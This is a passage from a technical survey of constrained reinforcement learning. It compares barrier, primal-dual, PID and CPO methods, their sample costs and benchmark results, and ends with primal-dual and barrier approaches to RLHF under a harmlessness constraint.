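| 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.59 | 0.01 | 5.00 | towards careful |
| 0.599 | 0.001 | 50.00 | towards careful |

The policy settles at $p=0.55$, which costs 0.05 of reward. In general, suppose the final policy $\pi$ maximises the Lagrangian at its own weight $\lambda=\eta/(V_g^\pi-b)$. The best constrained policy has no shortfall, so its Lagrangian value is at least $V_r^\star$, and therefore

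$$V_r^\star\le V_r^\pi+\lambda\,(V_g^\pi-b)=V_r^\pi+\eta.$$

The loss is at most $\eta$, or $m\eta$ with $m$ constraints.

The barrier works only while the policy strictly satisfies the constraint. A plain gradient step of size 4 from $p=0.5$ lands at $p=0.622$, where the slack is −0.022. The weight formula then gives −2.2, so the next step pushes the policy further towards fast. A negative weight in the logs is therefore a reason to stop the run immediately and return to the last safe policy.

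### Step sizes and samples for the barrier

The learner must begin with a policy that is safe by a known margin, because even the first policy it runs has to be safe. The Slater condition is not enough, since it assumes only that such a policy exists, not that the learner knows one. In practice, the starting policy might imitate a cautious hand-written controller.

From there, Ni and Kamgarpour limit the length of each step. Let $\underline\alpha$ be a lower confidence bound on the slack, $\bar\beta$ an upper confidence bound on how steeply the utility changes in the direction of the step, and $M$ a bound on how fast that slope can itself change. The parameters may move by at most

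$$\frac{\underline\alpha}{\sqrt{M\underline\alpha}+2\bar\beta}.$$

A step of length $s$ lowers the utility by at most $\bar\beta s+\tfrac12Ms^2$. The limit on $s$ keeps this at or below $\underline\alpha/2$, so a single step can use up at most half of the slack. In the example, $M$ is about 0.1, and the limit is 0.167 at $p=0.5$ and 0.019 at $p=0.59$, so steps become shorter as the policy approaches the boundary. The convergence proof also needs a second limit, which shortens the step where the barrier curves sharply.

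Estimates must also be more accurate near the boundary. An error $e$ in the slack changes the weight on utility by about $\eta e/(V_g-b)^2$. Close to the solution, the slack is of order $\eta$, so the change is of order $e/\eta$. The algorithm stops when its estimated gradient is shorter than $\eta/2$, so $e$ must be of order $\eta^2$, which takes on the order of $\eta^{-4}$ trajectories per update. In the two-action example with $\eta=0.05$, this means an error of 0.0025 and about 40,000 plays per update.

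The error from the starting policy shrinks at least as fast as $\exp(-C\mu_F\eta^2T)$ over $T$ updates, where $C$ is a constant and $\mu_F$ is the Fisher non-degeneracy constant. The number of updates is therefore of order $\eta^{-2}$, up to logarithms. Setting $\eta=\epsilon$ gives a total of

$$\tilde O(\epsilon^{-6})$$

samples for a final policy whose optimality gap is of order $\epsilon+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}$. With $m$ constraints, all the policies are safe together with probability at least $1-mT\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability allowed for each constraint and update. Small values of $\delta$ are cheap because the number of trajectories grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$. For 10,000 updates and 99% overall confidence, $\delta$ has to be one in a million, which takes about three times as many trajectories as $\delta=0.01$.

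This is $\epsilon^{-2}$ times as many samples as C-NPG-PD needs, or a hundred times as many at $\epsilon=0.1$. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the extra samples to safe exploration but leave open whether a better method could avoid them. Their method needs $\tilde O(\epsilon^{-7})$ samples to also keep the average reward during training within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. However, it uses only ordinary runs from the starting distribution, whereas C-NPG-PD has to start runs from sampled states and actions.

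The proof also assumes Fisher non-degeneracy, which fails for softmax policies that become nearly deterministic. It further assumes that, near the boundary, some change in the parameters raises every nearly violated utility at no less than a fixed rate. Without this condition, the policy can come within about $e^{-1/\eta}$ of the boundary. At $\eta=0.05$ that slack is roughly $2\times10^{-9}$, too small to measure with any realistic number of runs.

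The algorithm, LB-SGD, comes from earlier work by Usmanova and colleagues on general constrained optimisation. Their analysis, applied directly to policy gradients, guarantees only an approximate stationary point, after $\epsilon^{-7}$ samples. Ni and Kamgarpour compared their version with IPO, a barrier method with a fixed step size, in a grid world. LB-SGD stayed safe and converged to the optimal policy, whereas IPO's step size had to be tuned by hand to keep it safe.

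### Safe gradient flow

A barrier keeps the policy away from the boundary even when the best policy lies on it. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this loss by choosing each step $d$ as the solution of a small optimisation problem. In utility form, it is

$$\max_d\ \nabla V_r^\top d-\frac{\|d\|^2}{2h}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla V_g^\top d-\frac{\|d\|^2}{2h}\ \ge\ -\alpha h\,(V_g-b).$$

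Here $h$ is the step size and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the policy may approach the boundary. If $h$ is small enough for the quadratic term to bound the effect of the curvature of $V_g$, the new slack is at least $(1-\alpha h)$ times the old one, so a safe policy stays safe when the values are exact.

The problem has a closed-form solution,

$$d=\frac{h}{1+u}\big(\nabla V_r+u\,\nabla V_g\big),$$

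where $u$ is zero if the plain reward step already satisfies the condition. The number $u$ acts as a multiplier, but the method computes it afresh from the current slack and gradients. Nothing accumulates from earlier rounds, so the delay behind the circling of NPG-PD does not arise.

In the two-action example with $h=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a run that starts at $p=0.5$ moves to 0.538, 0.564, 0.580, 0.589 and 0.594. The slack eventually shrinks by nearly half at each step, and $p$ approaches the optimal 0.6 from the safe side.

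This method also needs many more episodes near the boundary. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for the number of episodes that keeps the next policy safe with probability at least $1-2\delta$. With exact values and $\delta=0.01$, it gives about 1,200 episodes at $p=0.5$ and about 400,000 at $p=0.594$. If the current number is too small according to the estimates, the user collects more episodes before taking the step. The guarantee also covers policies that appear slightly unsafe, so this method, unlike the barrier, can recover from a small violation.

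Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker convergence result than the one for the barrier method, but they do not assume Fisher non-degeneracy or a small transfer error. With enough episodes and updates, at least one policy in the run is close to a Kuhn-Tucker point, which may be far from the best policy. This trade-off is reasonable if safety during training matters more than optimality.

### Limiting the total violation

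Without a safe starting policy, the learner cannot avoid some violation during training and can only limit the total. The theory for this case mostly covers episodes of $H$ steps with few states and unknown transition probabilities. Papers in this area call the hard violation "strong". They define strong regret similarly, as the sum of the positive optimality gaps $[V_r^\star-V_r^{\pi_t}]_+$ over $T$ episodes, so that a high-reward unsafe episode cannot offset the regret from a low-reward one.

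Efroni and colleagues had already obtained strong bounds of order $\sqrt T$ in 2020, but their algorithm solves a linear programme in every episode. Müller and colleagues instead used regularisation to damp the oscillation that causes the cancellation, and their 2024 bounds are of order $T^{0.93}$ for both quantities. At that rate, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes.

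*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) achieves $\sqrt T$ strong regret and violation without linear programmes or regularisation. In each episode, the multiplier is 0 if an optimistic estimate of the utility meets the threshold and $(H+1)/\xi$ otherwise. The policy step can handle jumps between these values because it uses an existing algorithm for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes.

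The large value removes cancellation because every policy satisfies

$$V_r^\pi-\frac{H+1}{\xi}\,\big[b-V_g^\pi\big]_+\le V_r^\star.$$

After the penalty, no policy can do better than the best constrained one, so no episode has a negative gap that could offset another episode's positive gap. In the two-action example with $H=1$ and $\xi=0.6$, the penalty factor is 3.33, and the alternating learner's penalised values are 0.3 at $p=0.3$ and −0.1 at $p=0.9$. These average 0.1, compared with the optimal 0.6, so averaging no longer makes the learner look optimal.

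For one constraint, $S$ states (counted separately for each step of the episode) and $A$ actions, the strong violation is

$$\tilde O\big(H^3S\sqrt{AT}+H^5\big),$$

and the strong regret bound is larger by a factor of $1/\xi$. With $H=10$, $S=100$ and $A=5$, the violation bound drops below the trivial limit of $HT$ only after about 500 million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The algorithm needs the value of $\xi$ as an input. It also gives no guarantee for the final policy.

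### Margins that shrink during training

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) combines regularisation with a raised utility threshold. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, takes one regularised policy step and one multiplier step per episode, using optimistic estimates of reward and utility. In episode $t$ it uses the threshold $b+\kappa_t$ in place of $b$, and the margin $\kappa_t$ shrinks as the estimates improve.

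Earlier methods with margins chose them so that their sum over training covered the total error. That is enough for the soft violation, but to limit the strong violation, FlexDOME's margin has to cover the error in each episode. Let $\Phi_t$ be the combined distance of the policy and the multiplier from the solution of the regularised problem with the raised threshold. Zuo and colleagues prove that, once the margin is small enough,

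$$\big[V_r^\star-V_r^{\pi_t}\big]_+\le H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t}+H\tau_t\log A+\frac H\xi\,\kappa_t,$$

$$\big[b-V_g^{\pi_t}\big]_+\le\Big[H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t}+\frac{4H}{\xi}\,\tau_t-\kappa_t\Big]_+,$$

where $\tau_t$ is the weight of both regularisers. The margin lowers the violation bound and raises the reward bound.

The best schedule balances the regularisation bias against the square root of $\Phi_t$. Estimation errors shrink roughly as $t^{-1/2}$, and $\Phi_t$ settles at about this error divided by $\tau_t$. With $\tau_t=t^{-1/6}$, $\Phi_t$ is of order $t^{-1/3}$, so its square root is of order $t^{-1/6}$, the same as the bias. A margin of order $t^{-1/6}$, with a large enough constant and a logarithmic factor, covers both. The violation is then zero from some episode onwards, so the total strong violation is $\tilde O(1)$. The margins add up to order $T^{5/6}$, which is the order of the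 strong regret. After a million episodes, ignoring constants, the strong regret is of order 100,000 here and 1,000 for Stradi and colleagues.

The constant bound on violation can be large because it includes the maximum violation $H$ for every episode in which the margin is still too large for the analysis. This phase lasts on the order of $(H^3C_B)^3$ episodes times a logarithmic factor, where $C_B$ depends on the problem's size. For $H=5$ and $C_B=1$, it lasts about 20 million episodes.

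The experiments used 20 states, five actions and $H=5$. FlexDOME kept the constraint violation near zero, while two other primal-dual methods accumulated violations. It earned slightly less reward than the better of the two. Zuo and colleagues found the theoretical margin too conservative and multiplied it by $10^{-5}$, so the results support combining a margin with regularisation but hardly test the schedule in the theorem.

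With fixed parameters, a second theorem guarantees a final policy with zero violation and an optimality gap of order $\epsilon$ after about $\epsilon^{-4}$ episodes. This count appears to leave out the estimation error, which is of order $\epsilon^2$ after $\epsilon^{-4}$ episodes. Dividing it by $\tau=\epsilon$ and taking the square root gives $\sqrt\epsilon$. Reducing this to $\epsilon$ takes $\epsilon^{-6}$ episodes.

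### Online learning with many states

Tran and colleagues also obtain a bound of $\epsilon^{-6}$ episodes in the tabular case, improving on the $\epsilon^{-14}$ implied by the analysis of Müller and colleagues. In the older proof, the multiplier's interval grows as $1/\epsilon$, so $\tau$ must be of order $\epsilon^2$. The new proof uses a fixed interval long enough that the regularised multiplier never reaches its end. The shortfall then equals $\tau$ times the multiplier, so $\tau$ can be of order $\epsilon$.

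Their main result covers problems where rewards, utilities and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, and it extends to more general classes of value functions. If the learner reuses all past episodes and the policy class can represent every update, the number of episodes still scales as $\epsilon^{-6}$, with a factor of order $d^3$ in place of the number of states. If each update uses fresh episodes, the number scales as $\epsilon^{-10}$. It also grows steeply with the horizon $H$. With $H=10$, $\xi=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the factors for horizon and accuracy alone come to $10^{22}$ episodes. The final policy may still fall short of the constraint by $\epsilon$, plus a term for updates that the policy class cannot represent, so this method also needs a margin.

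When the features are unknown, the learner has to explore to find them. Zhou and colleagues accept a policy as safe only if its estimated utility, minus an allowance for uncertainty, meets the threshold. Over $K$ rounds, the returned policies have a hard violation of order $\sqrt K$ and an ordinary regret of order $K^{3/4}$. For the executed policies, which add random exploration, both orders rise to $K^{7/8}$. At $K=10^6$, the violation orders are 1,000 for the returned policies and about 178,000 for the executed ones, where each round can contribute at most 1. Zhou and colleagues also list three methods with zero hard violation and regret of order $\sqrt K$, but all three require a known set of safe actions.

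### The price of each demand

The table omits constants and logarithms. The terms for restricted policy classes also come on top of the stated losses.

| What meets the constraint | Method | Data | Loss of reward | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over training | C-NPG-PD | $\epsilon^{-4}$ trajectories | $\epsilon$ on average | $\xi$ |
| Final policy | RPG-PD, log-linear | $\epsilon^{-14}$ samples | $\epsilon$ | $\xi$ |
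| Every policy, with high probability | Ni and Kamgarpour | $\epsilon^{-6}$ samples | $\epsilon$ for the final policy | a safe policy, smoothness bounds |
| Every policy, with high probability | Mestres and colleagues | set at each step | no bound relative to the best policy | a safe policy, smoothness bounds |
| Training, up to a total shortfall of $\sqrt T$ | Stradi and colleagues | $T$ episodes | $\sqrt T$ in total | $\xi$ |
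| Training, up to a nearly constant total | Zuo and colleagues | $T$ episodes | $T^{5/6}$ in total | $\xi$ |

If a simulator is available, an engineer can use it to train a safe starting policy, with the threshold raised by a margin large enough to cover the simulator's errors, and then test the policy in a few supervised runs. A barrier method or safe gradient flow can then continue training from that policy on the real system. The margin should be generous, since both methods need far fewer samples per update when they start well inside the safe set.

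## Running the methods with neural networks

Engineers who train neural networks under a constraint mostly use programs that no convergence theorem covers as written. A common choice is PPO-Lagrangian, which Lu and colleagues trace to Ray and colleagues (2019). Like NPG-PD, it has a policy step and a multiplier step in each round, but it replaces most of the calculations in those steps with approximations that are quick to compute for a large network.

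### From NPG-PD to PPO-Lagrangian

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard policy gradient method that discourages large changes to the action probabilities in any one update. With a multiplier added, a round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of, say, 20,000 steps.
2. Train two networks, the critics, to predict future reward and future utility from each state, and use them to estimate the advantages $\hat A_r$ and $\hat A_g$.
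3. Combine the advantages at the current price: $\hat A=\hat A_r+\lambda\hat A_g$.
4. Take several gradient steps on the same batch to increase

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min\big(q_\theta\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(q_\theta,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big],\qquad q_\theta=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

5. Raise $\lambda$ if the measured utility is below the threshold, and lower it otherwise.

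Steps 3 and 5 come directly from NPG-PD. Kushwaha and colleagues write the multiplier step in terms of cost as $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha(J_c-d)$, where $J_c$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is its limit.

Step 4 replaces the natural gradient step with PPO's clipped update. The clip removes the incentive to make a good action more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before. At $p=0.99$ and $\lambda=2$, a natural gradient step with $\eta=0.5$ raises the probability of careful from 0.01 to 0.0164, while PPO with $\varepsilon=0.2$ loses 99% of its gradient once that probability reaches 0.012. If every update raised the probability by only this factor of 1.2, reaching 0.4 would take 21 updates. Clipping protects the policy from a bad batch, but it also slows the response to the multiplier. The convergence proof for NPG-PD doesn't carry over to PPO, because the proof substitutes the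 exact multiplicative update into the performance difference lemma.

PPO-Lagrangian estimates advantages with critics instead of the separate runs that give sampled NPG-PD unbiased estimates. It adds up the critics' one-step prediction errors, giving less weight to later errors. At the settings Lu and colleagues use, an error 50 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.05, so anything much later affects the estimates almost entirely through the critics' predictions. This makes the estimates much less noisy but biases them wherever a critic is wrong, and bias weakens the averaged guarantees more than noise does.

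One guarantee still holds whatever method trains the policy. If the multiplier starts at 0 and takes plain gradient steps with no upper limit, the average measured shortfall is at most $\lambda^{(T)}/(\eta_2T)$. For example, after 500 updates with a step size of 0.001 and a final multiplier of 1, the average episode cost can exceed its limit by at most 2. A user can calculate this bound from the training log without relying on the critics' accuracy.

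Many programs update the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. If the shortfall stays constant, Adam moves the multiplier by about its learning rate per update, whether the shortfall is 1 or 100. The multiplier then no longer records the total shortfall, and the learning rate limits how far it can rise in a given number of updates. The runs of Lu and colleagues allow about 500 multiplier updates, so the lowest learning rate in their search, 0.0001, could raise the multiplier only to about 0.05, and the highest, 0.1, could raise it to about 50.

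### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no stored multiplier. At each update it looks for the parameter change $d$ that solves

$$\max_d\ \nabla V_r^\top d\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_g-b+\nabla V_g^\top d\ge0,\qquad \tfrac12\,d^\top F d\le\delta.$$

The first condition requires the constraint to hold after the step, according to a linear approximation. The second uses the Fisher matrix $F$ to limit how much the policy changes. If no step within this limit satisfies the first condition, CPO ignores reward and takes the step that raises utility fastest.

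With exact values and $\delta=0.01$, CPO's first step moves the fast-and-careful policy from $p=0.5$ to 0.570, where it reaches the limit on policy change. The second step moves it to 0.5997, where it reaches the constraint. From $p=0.9$, no permitted step restores safety at once, so CPO takes a pure utility step to 0.849. Like safe gradient flow, CPO has no lagging multiplier that would make it circle.

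CPO keeps the natural gradient's way of measuring a step. In large networks, an iterative solver and a line search replace the exact solution, and sampled estimates replace the exact slack and gradients. The original theory bounds the violation after one exact update by

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,a}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $a$ is the largest expected utility advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy over the old one in any state. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $a=0.1$ this is 140, although no value can exceed 100. The bound also says nothing about reaching the best constrained policy. Ding and colleagues list CPO among the methods that still lacked theoretical guarantees of that kind.

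### PID control of the multiplier

The ordinary multiplier adds up past shortfalls, which control engineers call integral control. In 2020 Stooke and colleagues proposed adding the two other terms of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. With the current shortfall $e_k=b-\hat V_g^{(k)}$, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_k=\big[\,I_k+K_Pe_k+K_D(e_k-e_{k-1})\,\big]_+,\qquad I_{k+1}=\big[\,I_k+K_Ie_k\,\big]_+ .$$

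The proportional term responds to a violation immediately and disappears when the violation ends. The derivative term responds to how the violation is changing, and some versions use it only while the violation is growing.

In the two-action example, with natural policy steps of 0.1, $K_I=0.1$ and no other terms, the distance from the solution grows by 17% per turn of the spiral. Adding $K_P=1$ makes the distance shrink by about 1.1% per update, or 76% per turn. Any $K_P$ above 0.1 turns the spiral inward here, unless it is so large that the policy overshoots within a single update.

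The proportional and derivative terms also add noise. If the measured utility has a standard error of 0.05, the integral term passes on only 0.005 of it at each update, while the proportional term passes on all of it. The derivative term is noisier still because it subtracts one noisy estimate from another.

A controller with only the proportional and integral terms gives utility the weight $[I_k+K_P(b-V_g)]_+$, which equals the weight in the augmented Lagrangian when $K_P$ is the penalty size. This explains why the proportional term damps the oscillation. But the augmented Lagrangian theorem assumes that the subproblem is nearly solved before each multiplier change, and a PID program typically takes only one PPO update between changes.

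### Tests on simulated robots

Ding and colleagues trained six simulated robots (Ant, Humanoid, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Swimmer) in the MuJoCo physics simulator to walk with a speed limit of 25. They compared NPG-PD with CUP, FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which limits the change in the policy directly instead of clipping. They reported that NPG-PD earned the highest rewards on Ant and Humanoid at a similar constraint cost, and roughly matched PPO-Lagrangian on Walker2d. On Hopper and Swimmer, it was competitive with CUP and FOCOPS, while PPO-Lagrangian did poorly on Hopper.

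These results appear as learning curves over three random seeds with 95% bootstrap bands, but three seeds are very few for such a band. About 3.7% of bootstrap samples (1 in 27) contain only the lowest of the three values. Because that is more than 2.5%, a simple percentile band runs from the worst seed to the best. If the results are spread symmetrically, this band misses the true mean a quarter of the time, because all three seeds fall on the same side of it.

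Lu and colleagues report final results on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark suite that assigns a cost when a robot moves too fast. The cost limit is 25, and each run lasts ten million steps. They ran their augmented Lagrangian method with two policy optimisers, PPO and the newer SPMA (softmax policy mirror ascent). Unlike the method in their theorem, the neural version takes ten policy updates per multiplier change instead of a number that grows during training. It also uses a separate learning rate for the multiplier, which the theorem ties to the penalty size.

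The table shows their violations converted into costs. The ranges after the returns are 95% confidence intervals over five seeds, with ten test episodes per seed.

| Task | Method | Final return | Mean cost (limit 25) | Cost of worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Augmented Lagrangian, SPMA | 3,202 ± 79 | 22.3 | 32.2 |
| Ant | Augmented Lagrangian, PPO | 3,043 ± 161 | 27.4 | 37.7 |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,224 ± 52 | 20.0 | 22.7 |
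| Ant | CPO | 3,011 ± 124 | 13.7 | 21.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Augmented Lagrangian, SPMA | 2,933 ± 70 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| HalfCheetah | Augmented Lagrangian, PPO | 2,934 ± 21 | 17.9 | 21.2 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,010 ± 37 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| HalfCheetah | CPO | 2,686 ± 419 | 31.2 | 93.6 |
| Hopper | Augmented Lagrangian, SPMA | 1,687 ± 8 | 18.9 | 22.3 |
| Hopper | Augmented Lagrangian, PPO | 1,644 ± 45 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
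| Hopper | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,675 ± 43 | 18.4 | 32.7 |
| Hopper | CPO | 1,683 ± 41 | 28.9 | 75.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the SPMA version satisfies the constraint most consistently, with the lowest mean and tail violations. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, the results support this only on Hopper. On Ant and HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian had the highest average return and a lower mean cost than the SPMA version, and none of its seeds exceeded the limit. The more modest claim that the augmented Lagrangian performs comparably to established methods is well supported.

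In half of the twelve rows, at least one seed ended above the limit. CPO's averages on HalfCheetah and Hopper break the limit because of a single seed each, and the other four seeds average 15.6 and 17.4. (The paper also gives 90th and 95th percentiles, but the values match interpolation between the two worst seeds, so they reveal nothing about the worst single episodes.)

Lu and colleagues tuned the methods unevenly. Their listed search grids contain 504 combinations for the SPMA version, 216 for the PPO version and 72 for PPO-Lagrangian, while they ran CPO at one fixed setting. The reported compute, about 800 CPU-hours at four hours per run, is enough for only 200 runs, so they cannot have tried every combination. They also removed from the baselines a common heuristic that rescales the policy objective by the multiplier, because it lacks theoretical support. This comparison and the one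 by Ding and colleagues were each run by the developers of one of the methods compared, which is a reason to treat small differences with caution.

In a smaller test, a convergence guarantee was a poor predictor of relative performance. Lu and colleagues trained log-linear policies in the cliff world, using 60 features for 84 state-action pairs. Their augmented Lagrangian method converged reliably. PPO-Lagrangian also did, although it has no guarantee, while the log-linear version of RPG-PD did poorly despite having one.

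### Diagnosing a failed run

The scale of the constraint can make the multiplier rise much faster than it falls. If an episode has 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, and each step of speeding adds 1 to the cost, a robot that speeds at every step exceeds the limit by 975, while a robot that never speeds is only 25 below it. With plain gradient steps, the multiplier can therefore rise 39 times as fast as it falls. After a bad start, the robot may stand still for a long time while the multiplier comes down.

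| What the logs show | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The multiplier keeps climbing and the violation remains | No policy in the class meets the threshold, or the utility critic is wrong | Train on utility alone and measure it in fresh episodes | Relax the threshold, enlarge the network or repair the critic |
| Reward and cost rise and fall in a regular cycle | No damping, or too large a multiplier step | Freeze the multiplier: the cycle should stop | Smaller multiplier steps, a proportional term, or more policy updates per multiplier change |
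| The policy is safe but idle, with a high multiplier | The multiplier has overshot | Continue a copy of the run with a lower fixed multiplier: reward should recover | Cap the multiplier, or slow its rise early in training |
| The running average is safe but the last checkpoint is not | Safe rounds offset unsafe ones | Test the checkpoint itself, over several seeds | Add damping, or keep an earlier checkpoint that passes with a margin |

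Picking the checkpoint with the highest reward among those that passed a noisy test favours checkpoints that passed by luck, so the chosen one needs a second test on new episodes. When the shortfall is small and steady, it makes sense to wait before trying any of these remedies, because the multiplier may still be rising towards its correct value, which at first looks the same as rising without limit.

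### Language models with a harmlessness constraint

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. These judgements often conflict, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous question may also be the most harmful. In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which treats helpfulness as the reward and harmlessness as the constraint. The state is the prompt with the conversation so far, and the action is the model's response. They tested it by fine-tuning the language model Alpaca-7B in three rounds.

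*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) describes a procedure in which annotators compare the same answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also label answers as harmful or harmless. The labels fix the zero point of the harm score, which is needed to enforce a threshold. Comparisons alone cannot fix it, because adding a constant to every answer's harm score changes which answers are acceptable without changing any comparison.

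Safe RLHF then fits a reward model and a cost model to these data and uses their outputs in a primal-dual loop. The method has no proven convergence rate. Liu and colleagues point out that both fitted models can be wrong, and that training moves the language model towards answers unlike those the annotators saw. The multiplier doesn't correct either problem, because it enforces only the harmlessness that the cost model predicts.

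### Replacing the fitted models with judgements

Liu and colleagues avoid the fitted models by converting evaluators' judgements directly into differences in return. They assume a known link function, which maps the difference in return between two answers to the probability that an evaluator prefers the second. Under the usual logistic link, if 73% of evaluators prefer the second answer, its return is about 1 higher. For the multiplier step, evaluators judge whether single answers are harmless, and the share judged harmless gives the distance from the threshold.

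Each answer needs several evaluators because the link between an answer's score and its expected share of "harmless" verdicts is curved. Suppose two answers exceed the harmlessness threshold by 1 and a third falls short by 3, so that on average they violate the constraint by 0.33. Their expected shares of "harmless" verdicts are 73%, 73% and 5%, which average just over 50%. Converting this pooled share back to a score would make the policy look barely safe. Converting each answer's share before averaging gives the right result, but only if enough people judge each answer.

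One of the two algorithms uses the judgements to estimate advantages for NPG-PD. The other changes the policy parameters slightly in a random direction, has evaluators compare the old and new policies' answers, and estimates the gradient from the result. This second algorithm builds on PG-PD, whose averaged errors shrink only as $T^{-1/4}$, and human feedback adds further errors. Both algorithms have global guarantees for policies that can represent any behaviour on a finite set of states. A language model with a restricted set of trainable weights is far from meeting that condition.

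The conversion is also extremely sensitive to errors when evaluators nearly agree. At $\gamma=0.9$, returns can differ by up to 10. With a logistic link, the conversion can then multiply an error in the measured share of preferences by 22,000. At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is about $10^{43}$. The theory requires a bound that covers this worst case.

### Keeping every checkpoint safe

A guarantee of average safety gives evaluators little protection if they read answers from every policy during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the log-barrier method of Ni and Kamgarpour to binary judgements. The adapted method, ZO-LBPG, extends the safety guarantee to the slightly altered policies that it runs only to estimate gradients.

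Certifying a step requires a gradient estimate that is accurate at that update, so Chen and colleagues use a separate random direction for each pair of answers instead of one direction for the whole batch. They also generate both answers in a pair with the same random numbers. Two nearly identical policies then usually produce the same answer, so the comparison correctly shows no difference. With independent sampling, the answers would differ by chance even if the policies were the same.

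For $d$ trainable parameters, the method needs on the order of

$$\epsilon^{-6}+d^3\epsilon^{-5}\ \text{trajectories}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon^{-8}+d^5\epsilon^{-7}\ \text{human judgements},$$

up to logarithms. Chen and colleagues stress that the leading terms do not depend on $d$. That is true in the limit, but even with eight parameters the first term for judgements is the larger one only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00003. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the second term is more than 3,000 times as large.

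The experiments compared the method with the random-direction algorithm of Liu and colleagues in two settings. The first was a small CMDP with six states, three actions and three constraints, run over ten seeds. The second was a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, run over three seeds, with its original weights frozen and only eight added parameters trained. The evaluators were simulated in both settings. For the language model, their judgements were based on hidden scores from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models.

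| Setting | Method | Unsafe checkpoints | Lowest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CMDP, low noise | Primal-dual | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0.08 below the best reward of 5.31 |
| Small CMDP, low noise | Barrier | 0% | 0.081 | 0.58 below |
| Small CMDP, high noise | Primal-dual | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0.18 below |
| Small CMDP, high noise | Barrier | 0% | 0.127 | 0.93 below |
| Language model | Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.51 | Helpfulness 2.94 |
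| Language model | Barrier | 0% | 0.025 | Helpfulness 2.74 |

On the small CMDP, the primal-dual method's margin averaged close to zero over the second half of training, as its theory predicts, but about two thirds of all its checkpoints were unsafe. Chen and colleagues had chosen its step sizes to bring that average close to zero. Every other setting they tried also left at least a third of the checkpoints unsafe.

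Each margin in the language model test has a standard error of about 0.05, so the lowest reading of 0.025 does not by itself prove that every checkpoint was safe. But the barrier run settled at a margin of about 0.17, and over several hundred checkpoints noise alone would produce a lowest reading of about 0.025. The experiments also used confidence widths and smoothness constants based on measurements instead of the theorem's much more cautious values.

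For now, the method needs more feedback than human evaluators can provide. Based on the batch sizes that Chen and colleagues report, each language model run used about 157 million simulated judgements to adjust eight parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts millions of parameters or more, and the $d^5$ term suggests that the method will not scale to that many without a different way of estimating gradients.

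The barrier method kept the model safe throughout training, but its answers were somewhat less helpful than the primal-dual method's. Helpfulness started at 2.39 in the barrier runs. The barrier method scored 2.74, while the primal-dual method averaged 2.86 even when only its safe checkpoints are counted. A developer who trains in private and can test each checkpoint before release may do better with the primal-dual method. The barrier method is worth the lost helpfulness when real people read the answers during training.
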